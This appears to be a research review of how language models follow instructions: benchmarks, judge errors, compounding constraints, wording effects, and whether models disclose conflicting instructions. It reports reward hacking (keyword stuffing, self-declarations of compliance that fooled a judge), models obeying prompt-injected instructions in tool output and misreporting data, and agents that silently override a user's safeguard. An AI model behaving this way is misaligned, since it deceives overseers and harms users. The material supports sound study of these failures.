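A program that counts keywords doesn't check whether the response answers the question. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this when they used their checking functions as the reward in reinforcement learning. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords. The trained model wrote the required words in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

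This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A milder form was more widespread. When GPT-4.1 graded the responses as answers to the original requests, without the constraints, it gave the trained model lower marks than the same model before training.

The researchers tried adding a second reward for answering the request. A response that met a constraint gained a point if a general reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point if not. This raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 21.3 to 31.6. But most of the improvement in following constraints disappeared, with the model scoring 30% on IFBench, compared with about 45% under the original reward and 25.5% before either kind of training.

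*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares this kind of training with an alternative called CALIF. Across five model configurations and 300 IFBench prompts, CALIF's response won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and lost 222. An IFBench score is therefore a poor guide to which of two responses is better overall.

The benchmarks also leave out some common kinds of constraint. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFEval and IFBench apply their constraints to the whole response and do not test whether it includes particular content. The user with the two reports might want the 100-word limit to cover only the summary, not the quotations. A checker that counts every word in the response would mark a correct answer wrong.

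### Rubrics and judge models

A simple program can't check some requirements, such as whether a summary suits a board of directors. For these, researchers use a judge model to check the response against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for that prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 1,645 conversations, with prompts and rubrics written by human experts.

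One of AdvancedIF's example rubrics, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, such as ordering the hikes from shortest to longest and replacing two trails the model suggested earlier. One response met six of them but failed the seventh because its headings were only bold, when they should also have been italic and underlined. AdvancedIF gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, so this one would score zero.

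GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 68.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet with 63.8%. These results date from November 2025, and all four models now have successors. Scores should be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that a model had failed while the experts were writing them.

GPT-5 scored 86.9% when all the instructions came in one message, 73.9% when some came from earlier turns and 72.8% when they came from a system prompt. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the rubrics average about seven, six and ten criteria respectively, and a longer rubric gives a model more chances to fail. Assuming errors on different criteria are independent, GPT-5 met about 98%, 95% and 97% of them. Rubric length therefore explains some of the difficulty of system prompts, but not that of instructions from earlier turns,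 which have the shortest rubrics.

He and colleagues also report that models follow instructions better when they reason at length first. Restricting the reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 7.5 points, but it lowered the newer Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 0.2.

Their results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, illustrate how little IFEval can now measure. The model scored 89.9% on IFEval but only 51.4% on AdvancedIF. When the researchers trained it with rubrics as the reward, its AdvancedIF score rose by 6.7 points and its IFEval score by 0.1.

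A judge model can also be fooled, though in different ways from a program. Early in this training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it credit for them. In response, the researchers added a criterion against such remarks to every rubric.

### How often judges are wrong

AdvancedIF used OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. The judge's agreement with human experts was only moderate, with an F1 score of 0.723. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1.

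*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in much more detail, using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Where no program existed to check a constraint, two people independently judged whether each response met it, and a third resolved their disagreements. The study then tested 22 judge models against these labels.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge at recognizing constraints that a response had followed. Its F1 score was 0.909, close to the 0.923 of people who had not worked on the labels. The responses followed about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85, and several of the open models scored no better than that.

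Finding violations is the harder part of judging, and the part that a user would most want done. On this task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, GPT-5.1 0.610 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.496, while people scored 0.744. If a judge misses violations about as often as it reports false ones, a score of 0.68 means that it misses about a third of the real violations and that about a third of those it reports are false.

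Wen and colleagues also had the judges rank several responses to the same instruction. One response counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. They scored the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a reversed order. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. Ignoring ties, these scores correspond to ordering about 80% and 88% of pairs correctly. General models did worse when they compared whole responses without a checklist of constraints. No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2.

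The judges were most accurate on numerical and format constraints, many of which a program could have checked. They were least accurate on style and on whether a response suited the situation, which a program can't check and where people outperformed them by the widest margin. They also made more mistakes when the instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the response. In short conversations with few constraints, they sometimes failed to recognize that a system prompt takes priority over the user.

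Repeated judging helps a little. When GLM-4.6, an open model, judged each case five times and the researchers took the majority verdict, its ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484. More repetitions didn't raise it further.

These errors matter more when a response must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that a response had met, a flawless response graded on ten criteria would fail almost one time in five. Violations that the judge misses raise the score. GPT-5's true score on AdvancedIF could therefore be higher or lower than 77.9%, and small differences between models on such a benchmark deserve little weight.

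Human labels also have limits. People who had not made the labels fell well short of perfect agreement with them, which suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a response meets some constraints.

### Benchmarks without unclear prompts

These benchmarks' creators all tried to remove unclear prompts. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Pyatkin and colleagues checked by hand for prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, and Wen and colleagues discarded constraints that were unreasonable, ambiguous or inconsistent.

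This filtering was reasonable, because nobody can mark an answer right or wrong if the question has two meanings. But it means that a model could score 100% on IFEval or IFBench without detecting a conflict or an ambiguity. Any of these filters would have removed the request about the two reports.

A model that asks a clarifying question would usually lose marks. In the single-turn version of IFBench, if a prompt requires ten palindromes and the model replies "Which report do you mean?", the scoring program would fail the reply for not containing them. That is reasonable when the prompt is clear, but a developer who uses the same programs as a training reward also teaches the model that asking a question gets no reward.

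Stating an assumption can also lower a model's score. If the model summarised the auditor's report in 97 words without saying which report it had chosen, it would pass both strict and loose checking. If it added a last line naming the report, it would exceed the word limit and fail strict checking. It would still pass loose checking, because one of the eight versions tested leaves out the last line.

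## What makes a model miss instructions that it can follow?

A model may meet a constraint almost every time when it is the only one in the prompt, yet miss it when the prompt contains a dozen others, when it is worded differently, or when it was given twenty messages earlier. A single benchmark score doesn't distinguish between these causes. They matter in practice because a user can shorten or reword a prompt but can't retrain the model.

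### How errors compound

Suppose a system prompt contains 20 instructions and the model follows each of them 97% of the time. If missing one instruction doesn't change the chance of missing another, the model would follow all 20 in about 54% of responses (0.97^20). To follow all 20 in 95% of responses, it would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

| Chance of meeting each instruction | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 | All 40 |
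|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Real instructions differ in difficulty, so a few hard ones can reduce a model's chance of following every instruction as much as many easy ones would. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed instructions given one at a time. It always included a title and always avoided commas when told to. It succeeded less often when told to write a required number of paragraphs (87%), characters (81%) or sentences (73%). If its errors were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of getting all three of those right together.

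*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how errors combine in 15 models. Each prompt had one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types, and programs checked whether the responses met them. Vasileva screened out combinations that no response could satisfy. One prompt required a short essay about renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

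With one constraint, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. With eight, they still met each constraint 41% of the time, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The pairs that did fail together usually depended on the same feature of the text. A response with the wrong number of sentences, for example, breaks every rule that refers to the sentence count. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, well below 5.7%. The average probably hides a few strong models that account for most of the successes.)

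The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. These thresholds don't apply directly to ordinary prompts, because they come from constraints people rarely ask for, such as writing an essay without the letter "e".

The rules in Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale*, are closer to what a developer might write. Five models wrote short essays under sets of 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every set, including a word range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80.

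Compounding explains only part of this decline. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in the longer lists as in the list of 10, its essays would have been perfect about 88% of the time with 20 rules, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. Each rule must therefore have become harder to follow as the list grew, perhaps partly because the model had to fit more required words into the same word range.

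Eliav also varied how the prompt presented the rules and found no change that reliably improved compliance. Most models followed rules in bulleted lists about as well as rules in plain text. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Which constraints get lost

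Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses as well as a pass or fail, which helps to distinguish misunderstanding an instruction from failing to keep to it. A 48-word response fails a 50-word target but earns a partial score of about 0.96. When models had to keep every word within a certain range of lengths, their average partial score was 50 points higher than their pass rate, so they had evidently understood the rule but broken it at some point in the response. When they only had to include a given word, the gap was two points. Compliance with large-gap constraints also tended to fall the most as other constraints were added.

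Including a given word is one of the easiest things to ask of a model, and models can now follow many such instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords. With all 500, even the best model included only 68%. Kutomanov's (2026) review of this research, *Instruction Capacity*, describes three patterns of decline. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of keywords and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost accuracy fastest while the lists were still short. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 keywords, the models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than the early ones, but position made little difference in very short or very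 long lists.

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test a year later, with models available in May 2026. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, found that these models could include all 500 keywords, so it lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the keywords in a list of 2,000.

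Arize's keyword test and Vasileva's test, in which GPT-5.5 had trouble with seven constraints, measure different things. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks about 50, so it would fail Vasileva's requirement that everything be right. A keyword also has to appear only once, anywhere in the report, while a ban on long words applies all the way through. Arize argues that developers can now put thousands of instructions in a single file, though it acknowledges that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. The evidence suggests that its conclusion doesn't extend to rules like "never use a word longer than eight letters".

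Instructions can also interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested models on random sets of up to 20 instructions from a pool of 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions given alone but 60% of those in sets of 20, and GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 96% to 20%. Some failures were unavoidable because random sets often contain contradictory instructions, such as limits of at most 50 and at least 150 words. But roughly 12% of compatible pairs also failed more often than independent errors would predict. For example, no response satisfied both a request for exactly five bullet points and a request for a section on assumptions.

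This is consistent with the near-independence Vasileva found, since Vasileva chose constraints partly for how well they combine. Developers rarely choose the instructions in their prompts this carefully. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize the instructions into a checklist, merge overlapping ones and note which should take priority in a conflict. For sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.6's.

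Vasileva had three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any of the responses met every constraint. The improvement over a single attempt was only about two-fifths of what five independent attempts would give. The responses nearly always differed, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Whether a model succeeds therefore depends a good deal on the particular prompt, including how the user words it.

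### Small changes in wording

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on variants of the IFEval prompts. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt: three rewordings, three with an additional compatible constraint, and three with a slightly different constraint or task. For example, one prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A reworded version asks for a "blog-style article" of the same length, and another variant changes the length to around 450 words.

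GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and all ten versions in 78.4%. It was still the most consistent model in the study. The best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 92.1% on the originals to 71.0% on all ten versions.

These drops are less alarming than they look, because errors compound over prompts just as they do over instructions. If GPT-5 had failed at random 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all four wordings in about 85% of cases and all ten versions in about 66%. Its real scores were higher, so its failures must have clustered on certain prompts. Still, a user who succeeds with one wording can be less sure that the next will work than a score of 95.9% suggests.

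In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues changed only the number in a word limit, in steps of ten. The open model Qwen3-8B could meet a limit of "at most 600" words but fail many of the same tasks when the limit was 610, which should have been slightly easier.

The best-controlled evidence on wording comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked models to answer 100 simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the sentence stating the length. The table gives average compliance for 11 models.

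| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The awkward double negative did as well as the plain instruction, so negation alone doesn't explain the differences. Positive wording can also lower compliance. In a further test with nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" reduced it from 54.9% to 36.7%. The length of the sentence and the position of the number seem to matter too.

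People had little trouble understanding the wordings. For each one, at least 90% of the judgments from five annotators were that it required exactly N words. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant this, yet the models complied with it 12 points less often than with the plain version.

The wording of an instruction can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N". A benchmark that words each constraint only one way partly measures how well that wording suits each model.

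The effect was smaller when Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, and it reversed when they asked for JSON, a structured data format, where the "avoid" wording did best. They ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so a model that can use reasoning to count its words might be less sensitive. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what to do rather than what not to do, such as requesting flowing paragraphs instead of banning Markdown. That advice is reasonable for word counts, provided the instruction is also short.

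### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often don't give all their requirements in one message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole request at once. The models did nearly as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original request, so splitting the requests lost little information.

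Models did worse because they made assumptions in the early turns, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it too heavily. Their best performance fell only a little, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

Suppose the user with the two reports first asks for a summary of "the report", and mentions three messages later that the board must decide whether to accept the consultant's advice. A model that had assumed, without asking, that the user meant the auditor's report would need to discard its draft and start again. If it only adds a sentence about the decision, the final answer will still be based on that early guess.

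Newer models still have difficulty with instructions from earlier in a conversation, as GPT-5 did on AdvancedIF. Kutomanov also summarizes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark with 50-turn conversations and constraints taken from real chats. Compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% when the user gave several constraints at the start, and by more than 40% when the user added them one at a time. Replacing a constraint halfway through the conversation restored compliance, but it then declined faster.

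These tests show that models stop following old instructions, which is slightly different from sticking with an early guess. They don't establish whether the newest models would still do 39% worse if details arrived gradually.

Models miss some instructions because they have trouble finding them again. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, models had to apply up to six formatting rules scattered over a conversation about images. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. A 2026 experiment by Mittal, which Kutomanov also describes, combined formatting rules with a harder task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and it fell most for rules about the end of the response. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to at least 90%. Users can do the same by restating everything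 that still applies in one message, or by pasting it into a new conversation.

### When more reasoning helps

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which lets them count words or check a draft against a list. In the AdvancedIF results, restricting this reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance much more than Gemini 3 Pro's. But a model can reason for too long or about the wrong thing.

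Vasileva tested whether telling a model to plan before writing helps. Three models got either a prompt with planning steps or a control prompt without them, with the same budget of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. Raising the output limit did help. DeepSeek V4 Pro could then handle four constraints at least half the time, up from two. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up tokens that it needed for the answer.

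Having the model check and revise a finished response also helped some models. It raised the share of fully correct responses by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. Weaker models probably gain more because they leave more mistakes that checking can catch.

Very long lists of instructions can make reasoning counterproductive. When Arize asked for more than 5,000 keywords in a report, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Eliav saw a similar problem in Gemini 3.5 Flash when a prompt gave 40 or more rules as running prose or a table. The response often contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's own check of the rules, with no essay. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18 points lower when they were in prose than when they were in plain lines, while the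 format barely affected the other four models.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 warns developers that a higher reasoning setting isn't automatically better. If a task has conflicting instructions, no clear stopping point, or unrestricted access to tools, more reasoning can lead to unnecessary searches and worse output. OpenAI recommends that developers raise the setting only when their own tests show a measurable gain. Anthropic gives a related warning about Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work without being told to. Verification instructions left over from prompts for older models can make it check too much, which adds time and expense.

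Extra reasoning thus seems most useful when the model has something definite to check and enough room left to write the answer. Extra reasoning can't supply a detail the user left out.

### Reading instructions literally

A model can also follow every word of a prompt without doing what the person wanted. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 "interprets prompts in a literal and thorough manner" and presents this as an improvement. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the distinctive behaviours of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

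In an example from Anthropic, a programmer asks Claude to "suggest some changes" and gets only suggestions. People often phrase requests indirectly to be polite, and a programmer who has given an agent access to the file may well expect it to make the changes. As models get better at doing exactly what a request says, they will more often disappoint people who relied on them to infer what was left unsaid.

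Exaggerated instructions that compensated for an older model's weaknesses can also make a newer model overcorrect. Developers used to write things like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models didn't use their tools enough. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts, so the same sentence can make them use the tool too often. OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-5.5 to keep "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions, and not to carry over every instruction from an old prompt.

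Training may contribute to this. A program that checks constraints can reward a model for satisfying only the wording of an instruction, as with Pyatkin and colleagues' model that only repeated keywords. But neither company says this is why its models have become more literal.

The case for literal reading is that it gives people control. A developer's prompt may govern thousands of conversations that the developer never sees, so a rule needs to mean the same thing in each one. When a literal model does something unwanted, the developer can usually find the words that caused it and change them. A model that sometimes acts on a guess about what the developer meant is much harder to correct.

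Models that infer too much also do unwanted work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to create extra files and add flexibility to code that nobody had requested. When a model can change files, taking a request too literally is often the easier mistake to correct. A programmer who wanted only suggestions would have to find and undo the edits, whereas one who wanted edits and got suggestions can reply "yes, do that".

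Developers can test a prompt many times and refine its wording, but someone typing a quick request into a chat app usually can't, and may not know that "can you suggest" and "change this" will produce different results.

Giving the reason for an instruction can reduce the need to word it precisely. Anthropic recommends replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given this reason can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce, which the original rule, taken literally, would allow.

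## Do models tell the user when two instructions conflict?

When two instructions conflict, a model has to break one of them, even if it could follow either one alone. It can still choose the right one to break and tell the user what it did.

Some conflicts have a correct answer. If a developer tells the model to reply only in English and a user asks for French, the chain of command puts the developer first, and a test can check whether the model complied. No such rule settles a conflict between instructions of equal rank, such as the word limit and the full quotations in the two-reports request. Only the user knows which of the two matters less, so a model that picks one without saying so makes that decision for the user.

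### Two opposing personas in one prompt

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between instructions of equal rank by giving models two opposing personas in one system prompt, with neither taking priority. One of the eight pairs required the model to be both a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider. Others combined a buyer and a seller, a conservative and a progressive, and a supportive ally and a critic.

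The models then answered 20 ordinary requests for each pair, drawn from published datasets and questionnaires. For the two attitudes to risk, one request was about whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Half of the requests leaned towards each persona to avoid favouring either. Under the same system prompts, the researchers also asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible. A judge model sorted the responses by how far they acknowledged a conflict.

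| | Says that both personas cannot be fully satisfied | Only mentions a tension | Mentions no tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Ordinary request | 7% | 43% | 50% |

The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of their answers to the direct question, but in only half of their answers to ordinary requests. Lee and colleagues argue that an inability to recognize the conflict can't explain these omissions.

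That is probably right, but the 96% is a generous count. A response counted as mentioning a tension even if it called the personas contradictory at first sight and then explained how to reconcile them. Only a third of the direct answers said that something had to be given up. Asking about compatibility also makes a model look for a conflict in a way that asking about horse racing doesn't. The results show that the models could find the conflict when asked, but not that they had noticed it during the ordinary task and didn't mention it. The prompts also told them to answer as a single person, so explaining the conflict would often have meant stepping out of character.

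All five models had this gap, but its size varied. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest: it acknowledged the conflict nearly every time it was asked directly, but rarely otherwise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict without being asked. The other models were GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and all five are small or medium-sized, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

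### How the models picked a winner

In 45% of responses to ordinary requests, the models sided with one of the two personas. They blended the two in 30% and presented them as separate viewpoints in 23%. In the remaining 2%, they either refused or asked the user which persona to follow.

Across all eight pairs, the two sides won about equally often, but the model strongly preferred one side in some pairs. When it was both buyer and seller, its responses sided with the buyer more often than with the seller, by 34 percentage points. When it was both an exacting analyst and a plain-speaking explainer, it almost never sided with the analyst.

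Blended answers often leaned one way too. The judge placed each response on a scale between the two personas, and 35% of the blends were off the midpoint. For the buyer and seller, 62% of the blends leaned towards the buyer. A second judge model, GLM-5.2, found about the same mix of strategies but put 54% of the blends off the midpoint. The lean is therefore well supported, but how often it appears depends on the judge.

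The order of the personas had little effect overall. Of the responses that favoured one persona, 52.5% favoured the one named first. The way the prompt combined the personas had a much larger effect. Naming two personas and describing each in turn produced more answers with separate viewpoints, while merging the descriptions without naming the personas produced more one-sided answers. Switching between such framings changed the distribution of strategies by about 28 percentage points on average, compared with about three points for rewording the phrase that joined the personas.

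A developer could therefore unintentionally change how often a model presents both sides, and could bias a product without writing a biased instruction. If a marketplace told its assistant to serve buyers and sellers equally, a bias towards buyers would be hard to detect in any one conversation.

### Contradictory constraints in one request

The personas are somewhat artificial, and a person can be supportive and critical at different moments. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more direct contradictions, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

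The dataset began with 100 simple, human-written requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style to each request, then wrote new constraints that each contradicted an existing one, covering up to nine types of conflict per request. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. Doubtful conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "brief", were rejected. Each new constraint was added separately to the end of its request, which gave 864 prompts with one conflict each.

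When He and colleagues asked models whether a prompt contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had the best average F1 score, 91.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.6% and GPT-4o 84.9%. About half of the prompts in each test contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored roughly 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 67.1%.

Even models that were good at detecting conflicts had a problem with false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores imply that it detected every conflict of five types, but also reported conflicts in 26 of the 100 prompts that supposedly had none. (The annotators may have missed real conflicts in some of those prompts.) Several models were also worse at detecting conflicts between different kinds of constraint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind and 74.6% when they weren't. The two-reports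 request contains this harder kind of conflict, between length and quotation.

The researchers then gave the conflicting prompts to six models as ordinary requests and classified the responses:

- The model answered without mentioning the conflict.
- It pointed out the conflict and asked the user what to do.
- It pointed out the conflict, chose a resolution and answered.
- It refused for an unrelated reason.

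When a prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed conflicts most often, in 45% of cases, asking the user in 36% and choosing a resolution itself in 9%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but mostly answered without mentioning them. Qwen2.5 32B did the same, even though it identified nearly all prompts with more than two conflicts when asked.

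The Claude models disclosed conflicts more often when a prompt contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned them in 32% of its responses to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% of its responses to prompts with five or six. Each conflict may give the model another chance to notice a problem, or several together may make the request look too confused to attempt. The higher rate does little for the user with the two reports, whose request contains only one conflict.

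Most of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and the Claude 3.5 models, came out in 2024. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer Claude models have since succeeded Sonnet 4.5. The results are good evidence that a model can detect conflicts well without reporting them, but they don't establish how often the newest models leave detected conflicts unreported.

Models can disclose far more conflicts if the prompt tells them to. He et al. added an instruction to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if there were any.

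| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asked about a real conflict, with the instruction | Asked needlessly, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

None of the four models asked unnecessary questions without the instruction, but with it, GPT-4o interrupted two in five users whose requests needed no clarification. A developer whose users rarely contradict themselves might reasonably prefer to use GPT-4o without the instruction.

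### When one source outranks another

When one instruction outranks the other, researchers mostly test whether the model obeys the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts of two kinds. In some, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as saying a banned word. In others, a user gives the model an innocent task, and a web page, email or file contains an instruction that the user never gave and the model should ignore.

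| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models obey a simple ranking of authority nearly all the time, but some others follow almost any instruction they find in a file. The task gets much harder when there are more levels of authority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored above 99% on conventional tests with two levels, but 39.5% on ManyIH-Bench, which has up to twelve. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ten models on that benchmark, at 42.7%.

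A model can score well on IH-Benchmark without telling the user that instructions conflict, because it passes if it upholds the higher-ranked requirement, whether or not it explains what it has set aside. Some failures are also invisible to the user. When a tool's output contained instructions to misreport the information in it, models resisted only 45.4% of the time on average. They resisted unauthorized attempts to close other people's support tickets 94% of the time, and a wrongly closed ticket is easier to notice than a false summary.

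McCauley and colleagues strengthened the system prompt in their test, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. This raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, the average score fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A model could fail this version by breaking the rule or by following it without using the prescribed words, so the drop doesn't mean that models broke the rule more often. It does suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model that follows a rule will also deliver a prescribed notice about it.

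*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) examined whether models disclose conflicts between instructions, as well as which instruction they follow. It tested 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a saved memory note. In one example, each of the five sources contained a different rule for capitalizing field names in the output, and Qwen3 8B followed the one in the tool result.

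How often models followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one depended heavily on the model family. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen 3 models followed it 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained on the ranking, 63% and 76%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar split among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the source of the instruction made no difference for others.

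Laddha and colleagues used keyword searches to check replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, and found that at most 2.92% in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged. The searches could have missed unusual wording. The figure also excludes replies in which the model stopped to ask. The larger gpt-oss model seems to have followed neither instruction in roughly a third of cases, and some of those replies could have been questions.

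The order of two instructions is a poor guide to which one a model dropped. When Laddha and colleagues put a user's instruction and a memory note in the same message, models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. But a study by He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow later constraints. The difference may come from the models or from the prompts. Laddha and colleagues used bare single lines, while He and colleagues added constraints to a long paragraph. A user therefore can't assume that a correction at the end of a message will override what came before it.

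### Agents that act without comment

Agents also encounter conflicts that no ranking covers. Many load both skill files and saved memories of the user's preferences, often into the same part of the prompt, with nothing to mark which takes precedence. In Pandey's example, a user says "deploy the application" when the agent's memory records one server address and the skill file requires another.

Pandey tested three open-weight models on 52 such conflicts. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the model did not mention the contradiction. When it acted through a tool call (a structured command to another program), it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. Tool calls don't require accompanying text, so its absence may reflect their usual format more than a decision to withhold information. Either way, the user isn't told about the conflict, and telling them after the deployment would be too late to prevent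 a mistake.

Some of the conflicts concerned permission. A saved memory might say never to migrate a database without the user's approval, while the skill file says to migrate it automatically if the structure doesn't match. If the model followed the skill file without telling the user, it would remove a safeguard the user had deliberately set.

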